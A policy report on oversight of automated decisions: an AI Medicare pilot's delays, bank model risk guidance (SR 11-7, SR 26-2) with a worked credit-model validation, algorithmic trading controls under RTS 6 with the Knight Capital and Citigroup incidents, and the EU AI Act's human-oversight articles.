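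Many of the early problems were delays. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. CMS questioned Virtix's "denial patterns" in Washington. Hospitals there reported waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures they had once completed in about two. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter, in Arizona, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Virtix told OPB that procedural problems were a natural part of a pilot (*Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, 2026).

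In Ohio, Innovaccer's software was so far from ready before the launch that the company told CMS it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. This probably harmed patients less than automatic refusals would have, but it meant that the company was not checking for waste.

EFF had also asked CMS for any accuracy or bias tests of the companies' software. EFF's list of the released records includes contracts, status reports and a guide to how CMS audits the companies, but no such tests. CMS is still releasing documents, so tests may yet appear.

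Congress could end the WISeR pilot before anyone knows whether its refusals were right. In June, a House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate narrowly voted against considering the pilot's repeal. The temporary law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026.

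## How banks show that they understand their models

For the past fifteen years, large American banks have been expected to test the accuracy of their lending models. Banks test, challenge and document their models through a practice called model risk management, which is probably the most developed way for any firm to show that it understands its software. It covers whole models, not individual refusals like the decorator's.

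### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued their main guidance on the subject, known as SR 11-7. The financial crisis had recently shown how badly banks' models could underestimate losses on mortgages. The agencies asked banks to keep a list of their models, to have people other than the developers validate them, and to review each one at least once a year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

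On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps most of the method, but it covers fewer tools and gives banks more freedom to decide how thoroughly to apply the method. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring.

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet total, and fixed rules not based on such theories. The definition covers a credit model built from decision trees. Earnest's automatic refusal of applicants with a certain immigration status would fall outside it, as would a list like the one behind Cigna's PxDx, though either can harm more people than a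 mediocre model does.

The agencies also define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 text referred to adverse consequences in general. An applicant who is mistakenly refused may lose her van, but the bank loses only a few hundred dollars of profit. Model risk management mainly protects the bank. Applicants benefit when their interests match the bank's, and otherwise they depend on the laws about discrimination and explaining decisions.

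### Deciding how much scrutiny a model needs

Suppose an American bank with $60 billion in assets wants to replace an old credit scorecard with a machine-learning model made of several hundred decision trees. The bank makes 400,000 personal loans a year, averaging $6,000 each. It earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $4,500 on a default. Like the decorator's bank, it lends only when the chance of default is below 10%.

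Under SR 26-2, the bank first works out the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the output, in this case $2.4 billion of lending a year, or 4% of the bank's assets. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and the agencies generally see more risk in models used to manage financial risks or help meet regulatory requirements. The bank uses this model to decide who gets credit, and it scores highly for both exposure and purpose. A model that predicts how many customers will visit a branch on a Friday would score low, and the bank might only need to list it and check occasionally that nobody had started using it for something more important.

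The bank also considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the weaknesses of its data. This model is complex because it combines hundreds of interacting trees. Its training data also have a weakness, because they cover loans made in 2020 and 2021, when emergency pandemic payments helped many self-employed Americans keep up with their debts.

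A material model with high inherent risk calls for a thorough validation, normally before the bank first uses it.

### Checking a model that has no theory

The validator first checks conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design, data and assumptions suit its purpose. Some models rest on a theory that she can examine. An option-pricing formula, for example, follows from assumptions about how share prices move, and she can check whether those assumptions hold in the market where the bank trades. A model made of decision trees fitted to data on past loans has no comparable theory for her to examine.

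For such models, the agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. They give no other reason for using these methods, but a better one is that both offer some grounds to expect that a pattern will continue outside the data the bank has already seen. A sound theory would provide such grounds, but without one the validator has to look elsewhere.

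An interpretability measure describes how the model responds to its inputs. The validator takes several thousand applications, changes one input at a time and records how the predictions change. When she raises applicants' existing debts, the predicted chance of default rises steadily, as it should. When she changes their income from regular to irregular, the predicted chance rises by only 0.3 percentage points on average. The bank's lenders find this hard to believe, since a self-employed borrower can lose most of her income in a bad month.

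Benchmarking compares the model with another one. The bank's old scorecard, built on loans from 2015 to 2018, predicts that 8.8% of a recent group of self-employed borrowers will default. The new model predicts 6.5% for the same group. If the validator had built a fresh benchmark from the 2020 and 2021 loans, that benchmark would probably have made a prediction similar to the new model's, because it would have been trained on the same unusual years.

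From these two results, the validator knows which predictions to examine most closely when she compares them with what borrowers did. Neither result proves that the new model is wrong, since the old scorecard may be out of date and experienced lenders can be prejudiced against irregular incomes.

### A back-test that passes overall

This comparison is called outcomes analysis, and testing a model on past cases with known results is called back-testing. The validator takes a random sample of 20,000 loans from 2024, which the developers did not use, and counts how many defaulted within a year. The bank's policy allows actual defaults to exceed predicted ones by up to 10%. SR 26-2 leaves such limits to each bank.

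| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual compared with predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 15,000 | 720 (4.8%) | 705 (4.7%) | 2% fewer |
| Retired | 3,000 | 150 (5.0%) | 147 (4.9%) | 2% fewer |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 130 (6.5%) | 182 (9.1%) | 40% more |
| All | 20,000 | 1,000 (5.0%) | 1,034 (5.2%) | 3% more |

The model passes overall, with only 3% more defaults than predicted, but among the self-employed there were 40% more. The overall figure doesn't reveal this because self-employed people took only a tenth of the loans, and because the model slightly overpredicted defaults among salaried and retired borrowers, which offset part of the error.

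Chance could explain the excess defaults in the whole sample but not those among the self-employed. If each of the 2,000 self-employed borrowers had independently had a 6.5% chance of defaulting, the number of defaults would typically have varied by about √(2,000 × 0.065 × 0.935), or 11, around the expected 130. The actual excess was 52, nearly five times the typical variation. For the whole sample, the typical variation is about 31 and the excess was 34. Defaults are not fully independent, since a recession can make many borrowers default at once, but 2024 was not a recession year.

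A validator who tests a model on enough groups will find one where it fails by chance. If a sound model fails her test 5% of the time, she should expect two or three false alarms across 50 groups. She can guard against this by choosing the groups in advance, for reasons such as the model's odd response to irregular income.

At a default rate of 6.5%, the bank would expect to earn an average of $175 on each loan to a self-employed borrower, but at 9.1% it earns $45. It makes 40,000 such loans a year, so it earns $5.2 million a year less than expected. If the model understates these borrowers' risk by the same proportion at every score, the bank loses money on average when it lends to those whose predicted default rate is above about 7.1%.

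SR 26-2 does not explicitly call for tests on separate groups of customers. It mentions back-testing and outlier analysis, and says the approach depends on the model's objectives, method and data. A bank that looked only at the bottom row of the table could argue that it had done an outcomes analysis, so it is up to the validator to recognize that the bottom row is not enough.

### What the validator writes, and who can stop the model

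The validator's report needs to tell the bank what it may do with the model, and not just how well the model performed. She might write:

> The model is suitable for salaried and retired applicants. The bank should not use it for self-employed applicants. In the 2024 sample, 182 of them defaulted, but the model predicted 130. This is probably because the training data come from 2020 and 2021, when public support reduced defaults in this group. The bank should score self-employed applicants with the existing scorecard until the developers retrain the model on later loans and I have tested it again. These results cover only loans that the bank made.

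The head of lending may not like this, because he has promised to launch the model in March and running two systems costs money. He proposes to launch it for everyone and fix the problem in the summer.

The outcome depends on whether the validator's criticism is an effective challenge, which requires expertise, independence and standing. The validator with the table above has expertise. She lacks independence if the head of lending decides her bonus, and she lacks standing if he can set her report aside and launch the model anyway.

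SR 11-7 said that control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models. SR 26-2 does not name anyone who must be able to block a model, so the bank has to decide this in its own policy. A sensible policy would let the head of model risk refuse or limit approval, let the head of lending appeal to the chief risk officer, and record both sides' reasons. SR 26-2 allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, provided that the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use. In this case, the head of lending chose the launch date himself, which is a weak example of an urgent need, and the chief risk officer upholds the restriction.

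The agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This helps a bank with four modellers, which can't easily keep a separate department to check their work. It is riskier at a large bank, where a separate reporting line is one of the few aspects of independence an outsider can verify. *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, a ProSight article for risk managers, also describes independence as becoming less a matter of organisation charts, and advises banks to be able to show that reviewers challenged the models effectively.

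### What an examiner reads later

Two years later, an examiner, who inspects banks for a supervisor, wants to know whether the bank understands this model. She can start with the model inventory, which lists the bank's models with enough information to understand their risks. This model's entry should give its purpose, owner, materiality and restrictions. From there she can follow the documentation to the validator's report, the appeal, the chief risk officer's decision and the later monitoring reports.

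Monitoring matters because a model can become less accurate even if its software stays the same. Suppose the bank had ignored the validator and then signed a marketing deal with a delivery platform, which raised the self-employed share of its borrowers from 10% to 25%. With the same default rates in each group, a new sample of 20,000 loans would have about 1,050 predicted defaults and 1,165 actual ones. Actual defaults would exceed predictions by 11%, so the model would now fail the bank's overall test. Under SR 26-2, banks should consider changes in products, clients and market conditions for this reason.

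The examiner should also look at how the bank's models depend on each other. If the bank's loss forecasts and capital planning both use this model's scores, a mistake in the scores for self-employed borrowers will also affect both. SR 26-2 calls this aggregate risk, and validating each model separately can miss it.

The restriction is the most persuasive item in the file because it shows that criticism changed what the bank did. An examiner who finds 200 validation reports but no model that was restricted, delayed or rebuilt should be as wary as she would be of a recruiter's log that records no overrides.

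### Models the bank did not build

Many banks would buy such a model from a supplier that keeps its code secret. SR 26-2 recognizes that banks may not receive the code, data or method, but its principles still apply. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep checking its results. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists "streamlined expectations" for validating suppliers' models among the main changes from the 2011 guidance.

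The bank can learn a lot without the code. It can run its old applications through the supplier's system and compare the scores with whether the borrowers repaid, which would produce the same table. It can also submit invented applicants who differ only in their income pattern. But it can't easily discover why the model gives irregular income so little weight. If the supplier won't even disclose which years its training data come from, the bank might see that the model fails for one group but be unable to predict which group it will fail for next. The bank should probably insist on that information before signing the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

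The agencies are also rewriting their broader guidance on suppliers. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists a proposal dated 11 September, and in November the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced more time for public comment.

### Whether the new guidance has less force

Unlike SR 11-7, SR 26-2 states that failing to comply with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism, which is probably the clearest way to read the two statements together.

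If an examiner finds that nobody tested the bank's lending model on self-employed borrowers, she can't criticise the bank simply for departing from SR 26-2. She has to argue that the omission was unsafe. That would be difficult with $5.2 million a year at stake in a $60 billion bank. She could argue it easily if the model had produced losses large enough to threaten the bank's capital, but by then the loans would already have failed.

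The formal change is smaller than the sentence suggests. The footnote cites rules that the agencies adopted in 2021, which already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. In practice, many banks had treated SR 11-7 as binding. In 2025 the OCC felt it necessary to tell community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate every model each year, according to its 2026 bulletin.

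That episode supports the agencies' argument that the old regime had become wasteful. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made the same argument in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), saying that supervisors had expanded the old guidance "beyond its original purpose". Suppose a bank has 600 models, 400 of them immaterial. Spending 120 hours a year on every model takes 72,000 hours. Cutting that to 10 hours for each immaterial model reduces the total to 28,000, and the time saved equals the work of about 25 people. Some of them could test the lending model on groups that nobody had examined. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, adds that the new text, unlike the old guidance, covers the danger of not using models at all as well as the danger of bad models.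 A bank that keeps a crude scorecard because validating a better model is too much trouble may make worse loans for years.

But a bank may use the saved hours to employ 25 fewer people rather than to work on its important models. The change also came as supervisors were becoming more reluctant to criticise banks generally. The OCC revised its policy on "matters requiring attention", the formal written concerns that examiners send to banks, to concentrate on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and legal compliance (Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*). The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap policies that raise the threshold for such criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

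Validators are the most likely to notice that the new guidance has less force than SR 11-7. Under SR 11-7, a validator could tell the head of lending that an examiner would object. Now she can say only that an examiner might object if the problem were serious enough, and the head of lending may be willing to take that risk. The new guidance is an improvement at banks whose managers already want good validation, but at other banks it takes away an argument that used to work.

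The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may apply to a smaller bank that has unusually many or complex models, or activities beyond traditional community banking. A $5 billion bank that makes most of its loans through an app and a single model bought from a vendor should be covered, but either the bank or an examiner has to recognise this. State supervisors have begun to address part of this problem. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, now have a common set of questions, documents and risk tiers that their examiners may use.

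### Generative AI and the promised consultation

SR 26-2 excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text and other content. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. SR 26-2 still covers other machine-learning models, such as the lending model.

A practical reason for waiting is that rules written around the back-test in the table would fit a language model badly. A validator can run the same application through the tree model twice and get the same score, but a language model may answer differently each time. Its supplier may also update it overnight, so test results from March may not apply to the system the bank is using in April.

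The exclusion still produces odd results. If an AI agent collects an applicant's documents, summarises them and passes the figures to the tree model, SR 26-2 covers the tree model but not the agent. Yet if the agent misreads a bank statement, the score can be wrong even when the tree model works properly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, argues that bankers have been left to sort out such concerns themselves. American Banker's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that attorneys general gave this warning in September.

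In April the agencies promised a public request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In June The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned, and it does not seem to have appeared since. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other top US regulators have meanwhile been questioning banks directly about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

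On 4 November the OCC, acting on its own, announced a framework for its examiners in its *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the name that a recent executive order gives to AI. The framework, OCC (2026), is meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It ranks risk by the possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much power to act the bank has handed over, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This seems a better starting point than the definition in SR 26-2, which would exclude the simple agent both as an agent and as a set of fixed rules.

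Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some principles of model risk management may still guide validation, with its scope, frequency and independence adapted to systems that change often or give varying answers. The law firm notes that the OCC's framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. The framework gives examiners good questions, but a bank with poor answers faces consequences only if the examiner can connect those answers to an existing legal duty or an unsafe practice. According to a footnote, the OCC prepared the document with AI's help, and a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" it.

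### The broader British approach

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, took a different approach in SS1/23, its principles for model risk management. It published the principles in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, so many small banks are not covered, as in the United States.

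The British definition of a model is wider because it includes methods with qualitative output, so it could cover a language model that labels a company's management "strong" or "weak". The PRA also asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of the principles to complex fixed rules that have a material effect on decisions. There is no general exclusion for generative AI or agents.

SS1/23 is also more specific about who is responsible for model risk than SR 26-2, which recommends clear roles but leaves the bank to assign them. Under SS1/23, the bank must give a named senior manager overall responsibility for model risk management. It must also assess itself against the principles at least once a year and report the results to its board. If the lending model had belonged to a British bank covered by the principles, the supervisor would have known whom to ask about the self-employed borrowers.

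The wide British definition can push thousands of minor tools into the inventory, which leaves staff less time for validation because they are busy listing spreadsheets. The PRA tries to limit this by letting banks sort models into tiers, taking account of explainability as part of a model's complexity. A bank active in both countries will probably find it easier to keep one inventory that meets the British definition, and then decide which entries to treat as models under the American one.

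International standards may eventually bring the two closer together. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the main economies, consulted on good practices for AI until July 2026, and Bowman used the consultation to argue for giving smaller firms flexibility, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*.

### Accepting less explanation in return for other safeguards

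Supervisors still disagree about how much of a complex model a bank must be able to explain. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong discuss this in *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. They point out that existing guidance often assumes simpler models than today's, and that the usual techniques for explaining complex models can be inaccurate or unstable. Two methods may give different accounts of the same model, as they did for the decorator's refusal.

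The paper suggests that supervisors could let a bank use a model that is harder to explain if the model performs better and the bank manages the risks in other ways, such as through closer monitoring, stronger control of data and human oversight. Where a bank uses a model to calculate its required capital, the supervisor could restrict which loans the model covers or impose an output floor. If the supervisor's standard formula requires $100 million of capital and the floor is 72.5%, the bank must hold at least $72.5 million, even if its own model produces a lower figure.

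The floor is attractive because it limits the damage from a model's mistakes even if nobody finds them or understands the model. But it protects only the bank's solvency, not the people whom the model wrongly refuses. Lending decisions have no obvious equivalent, since a supervisor can't sensibly require a bank to approve a minimum share of applicants.

Monitoring is a more general substitute, and whether it is good enough depends largely on how soon mistakes become visible. If the validator had tested the lending model only on other loans from 2020 and 2021, the model would have passed for self-employed borrowers too, because public support was also holding down defaults in the test data. The interpretability check would still have shown that the model barely distinguished steady incomes from irregular ones, and someone could have asked why before the launch. A bank could do without that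 warning for a model that detects card fraud, because customers complain within days when it blocks a genuine payment or misses a fraudulent one. Defaults on personal loans take much longer to appear, and by the time a year's defaults had exposed the problem, the bank would have made another 40,000 loans to self-employed borrowers using the same scores.

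## Trading algorithms that act too fast to review

A trading firm usually discovers a faulty model much sooner than a lender does, because its prices and positions change while the model runs. The firm also has much less time to react. An algorithm can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first, so requiring a person to approve each one would end this kind of trading. EU and UK regulators instead require firms to test their algorithms, set automatic limits on them and keep people ready to stop them.

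The EU's algorithmic trading rules apply when a computer decides at least one detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. A firm can't avoid them by having a trader approve every order. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's market regulators, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that the algorithm has still determined part of the order. Under data protection law, meaningful human involvement does take a decision outside Article 22, so an employer, unlike a trading firm, can gain from claiming that a person decided.

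### What RTS 6 requires

The detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU, and the official UK text still contained all the requirements below in June 2026.

Before a firm releases an algorithm that trades shares, it must test the algorithm on a system separate from live trading and check that it communicates properly with each exchange. The tests should establish that the algorithm does nothing unintended and keeps working when markets are under stress. Someone designated by senior management then authorises the release. The firm must also decide in advance how many companies' shares the algorithm may trade, on how many exchanges, and how large its orders and positions may become. Whenever the firm makes a material change to the software, it must record what changed,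 when, who made the change and who approved it.

Once the algorithm is live, the firm's systems must check its orders automatically before they reach an exchange. RTS 6 requires:

- price collars, which block orders outside a set price range
- a maximum value and a maximum volume for each order
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange
- a throttle, which switches the algorithm off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on

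If the maximum order value is £500,000 and a misplaced decimal point produces an order for £5 million, the limit blocks it. The firm may still send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

While the algorithm trades, both the trader in charge and risk staff who do not report to that trader must monitor it. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange, though it can't reverse completed trades. To cancel only some orders, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader is responsible for each one.

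Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, which is about the level of knowledge the ICO expects of a reviewer. They must have access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who has it. RTS 6 also requires risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge the traders.

Every year the firm must assess its own compliance and validate its algorithms, which includes testing its systems at twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. Its risk managers write a report, its internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. Supervisors can ask to read the report.

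### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the mistake.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 Knight began installing code on the router's eight servers to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

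When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the setting switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter to stop it. The router responded to 212 customer orders with over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. At that rate, even an alert that met the five-second standard in RTS 6 could have come after about 7,400 trades.

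Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not display it, and nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router within a second.

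Staff instead tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there too. Nobody could have reviewed 1,500 trades a second, and 45 minutes may have been too short to find a fault that dated from 2005, but it was long enough to disconnect the router. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If the loss had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved Knight about $400 million.

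A kill function is therefore of little use unless staff have a rule to stop the system first and look for the cause later. RTS 6 requires firms to have a policy on using the kill function. Staff also need to know that they won't be penalized for stopping a system that turns out to be working, much as a platform's reviewers need protection when they overrule its software.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, far less than its trading loss, without admitting or denying the findings. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that this was the SEC's first case under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

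The SEC also criticised Knight's review of its own controls. Staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. In March 2012 its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which the SEC held was not the same as certifying that the controls complied.

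### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup had far more automatic limits than Knight when a trader at its London-based broker made a typing error on 2 May 2022. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the error. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a risk from a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the order screen's box for units of a share index instead of its box for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

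The trader checked the size of the basket, but in a field that relied on a broken data feed. Without a price, the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible at once. Some were for hard blocks, which a trader can't override, but most were for soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings together, and overrode them without scrolling down.

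Reading every line might have helped less than expected, because the warning about the basket's total value gave no figure, only an explanation that market data was lacking. The number of warnings also doesn't fully explain why the trader clicked "OK", since the trader did the same on the next pop-up, which was short and valued the remaining orders at about $196 billion. The trader may have been clicking out of habit by then, but the notice does not establish this.

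The automatic controls stopped most of the basket anyway:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them before they reached the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| They began to trade, and other controls then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
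| They could still trade when the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the basket. It would have sold much more if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the whole day. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

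Citigroup's hard blocks capped each order at $2 billion but did not cap the basket as a whole. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, and 349 orders could have added up to nearly $700 billion without any of them breaching the limit. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, which was $4 billion in 2022. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had loosened this limit from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and had not reviewed it in the two years since.

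The staff monitoring the trades did no better than the limits. Because of staff leave, the team that normally did this had handed the job to another desk six minutes before the error. That desk escalated none of the 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate control team, whose system had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

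The trader had dismissed 711 warnings but found the mistake when a risk screen showed a large and growing negative position instead of the expected positive one. This is only one case, but it suggests that a firm should give its staff a few figures they can compare with what they meant to do, rather than a list of every limit they have breached.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, after a 30% discount for settling, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further £33.9 million. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had introduced a $4 billion limit on baskets, cut the limit on single orders to $250 million and restored the 5% limit on price movements. Since it made these changes so quickly, cost and technical difficulty probably had not prevented it from making them earlier.

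ESMA's briefing now says that traders should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit thoroughly with its risk and compliance staff. They should not be able to get round it by splitting up the order either. For soft blocks, the briefing recommends requiring some active input, such as entering the order's details again. Which detail the trader re-enters matters, because Citigroup's trader might well have typed 58 million into the units box a second time. If the software had asked for the total value in dollars, the trader would have entered $58 million, and the software could have compared this with $444 billion.

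### What firms' self-assessments leave out

The yearly self-assessment is supposed to find such gaps before a trader does. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The regulator read their latest self-assessments and validation reports, then questioned the firms about them.

The self-assessments were better than in the regulator's 2018 review, and all ten firms had adequate automatic checks on their orders. But some assessments skipped parts of RTS 6, such as outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders much. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for particular limits. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the suppliers to test them in simulated markets.

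Citigroup's 15% limit shows why it matters who is responsible for a limit. An emergency setting can easily become permanent if nobody has the job of reviewing it.

The FCA did not name the ten firms or say how many had each weakness. It gave all of them feedback. It also used attestations (formal confirmations from a firm) to make sure two of them improved, according to its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

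The British review created no new requirements, and the EU has since issued guidance without changing the rules. In a non-binding briefing, ESMA expects firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether they comply with each. That would expose the omissions the FCA found, but it might not expose a gap like Citigroup's. A firm could truthfully report that it limits the value of each order without noticing that it has no limit for a basket. A reviewer might find more by asking which single mistake could cost the firm the most and which automatic limit would stop it.

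According to the briefing, a firm that uses machine learning should also consider retesting an algorithm after retraining it, and should watch for small adjustments that add up to a material change nobody has tested. The firm must also be able to explain how AI affects the algorithm's decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

### What lenders and employers could copy

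Several of these controls would work well outside trading. A bank could use a new credit model for a few hundred applications a week before using it for the rest. A second person could check each installation with almost no effort, and the SEC thought this could have prevented Knight's loss. Trading firms must also know which algorithm sent each order. If a bank similarly records which version of its model scored each applicant, it can find everyone affected by a fault and reconsider their applications.

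Automatic limits can also catch sudden faults. Suppose a lender's software decides 1,000 applications a day and normally refuses about 200. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 13, so the lender sets the software to stop at 260 refusals. One morning the feed that supplies applicants' incomes fails, the model treats every income as zero, and the software refuses everyone. It stops after 260 applications, having wrongly refused about 208 people instead of the 800 or so it would have wrongly refused without the limit.

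The lender has time that a trader lacks, so it could hold the day's refusals until the evening and send them only if the total looks normal. Few applicants would mind waiting a few hours, and none of the 208 would get a mistaken letter. Stopping the software is harder than cancelling orders, though, because the applicants still need an answer. The lender would need staff or an older scorecard ready to take over.

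A limit on the number of refusals would not catch a steady error, such as a personality test that rejects good candidates but turns away the same number of people every day. Citigroup's trader saw a wrong position within about 11 minutes, but an employer has no screen that shows the good candidates it has turned away. The employer also cannot easily measure its losses from these mistakes, whereas Knight and Citigroup lost money the same day. If the prospect of such losses did not persuade two large trading firms to set sensible limits, an employer with no comparable losses will probably need more outside pressure.

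Even in trading, a firm's losses reveal only some of the harm, because an algorithm that manipulates prices may be very profitable for the firm that runs it. RTS 6 therefore requires a separate automated system that searches all of a firm's trading for signs of manipulation. Its alerts may arrive as late as the next trading day, and staff must follow them up. For lenders and employers, the nearest equivalent is to review a random sample of refusals.

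## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a machine's errors

Citigroup's trader received 711 warnings about the mistaken basket and had the authority to stop it, but still clicked "OK". One incident can't show how often people defer to a screen like this, but researchers have measured it in experiments. Their results matter for the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee AI tools used for hiring and credit and lists what those people must be able to do.

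### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the overseer must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when it goes wrong
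- remain aware of the tendency towards automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar

The article requires only that the overseer be able to stay aware of automation bias, not that she be able to resist it. A person can know that people tend to rely too much on software and still do so herself.

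Article 26 covers the deployer, such as an employer that buys a CV-screening tool. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. It must also tell people when it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

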